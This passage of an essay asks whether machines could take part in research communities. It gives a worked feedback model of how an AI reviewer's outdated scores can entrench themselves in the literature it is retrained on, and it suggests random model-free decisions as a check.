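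Whether a machine could take part in a community is harder to answer when results take years. Someone has to pay for an unorthodox project long before anyone can tell whether it works, and most unorthodox ideas are wrong. A machine would need a record like Joe Weber's, or a respected sponsor, before a laboratory would spend four years of a student's time on the machine's unusual idea.

### When models' verdicts enter the record

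A community's record shows what its members think only if their opinions determine what goes into it. Collins and Thorne suggest that a large, politically directed research programme on autism could change models' answers by adding to the literature, even if nobody altered the models themselves. A model that helped decide what gets funded, published and cited would also change the record its developer later retrains it on.

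Suppose reviewers used to give a topic 4 out of 10, but a discovery has convinced them that it deserves 8. A model trained on the old scores still gives it 4. The final score gives the model a weight of *m* and the reviewers a weight of 1 − *m*, and the developer retrains the model on the latest final scores every year. After *n* years, the final score is

8 − 4*m*ⁿ

The score reaches 7.9 after five years if the model and the reviewers have equal weight, but only 5.6 if the model has 90% of the weight. If the model has all the weight, the score stays at 4.

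The model would also look more accurate than it was. With 90% of the weight on the model's score of 4, the final score recorded in the first year would be 4.4. The model would be only 0.4 points from the record but 4 points from what the reviewers now think. A developer who tested it against the record would underestimate its disagreement with the reviewers by a factor of ten.

The calculation assumes that reviewers make up their own minds. If what journals publish also influences them, the topic could take even longer to recover. Citations could follow the same pattern, since researchers can't cite work that never received funding.

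This problem could arise with any machine, because even excellent judgement can go out of date. It can arise with people too, as when a powerful editor holds back a topic for years, but authors can usually send their work to a journal with a different editor. If many journals relied on the same model, a paper it underrated at one would probably be underrated at the next.

Journals and funders could reduce the danger by making a random share of their decisions without the model and labelling them in the record. Developers could then test and retrain the model on those decisions. Funders would also need to support some proposals the model had rejected, to see how they turned out.
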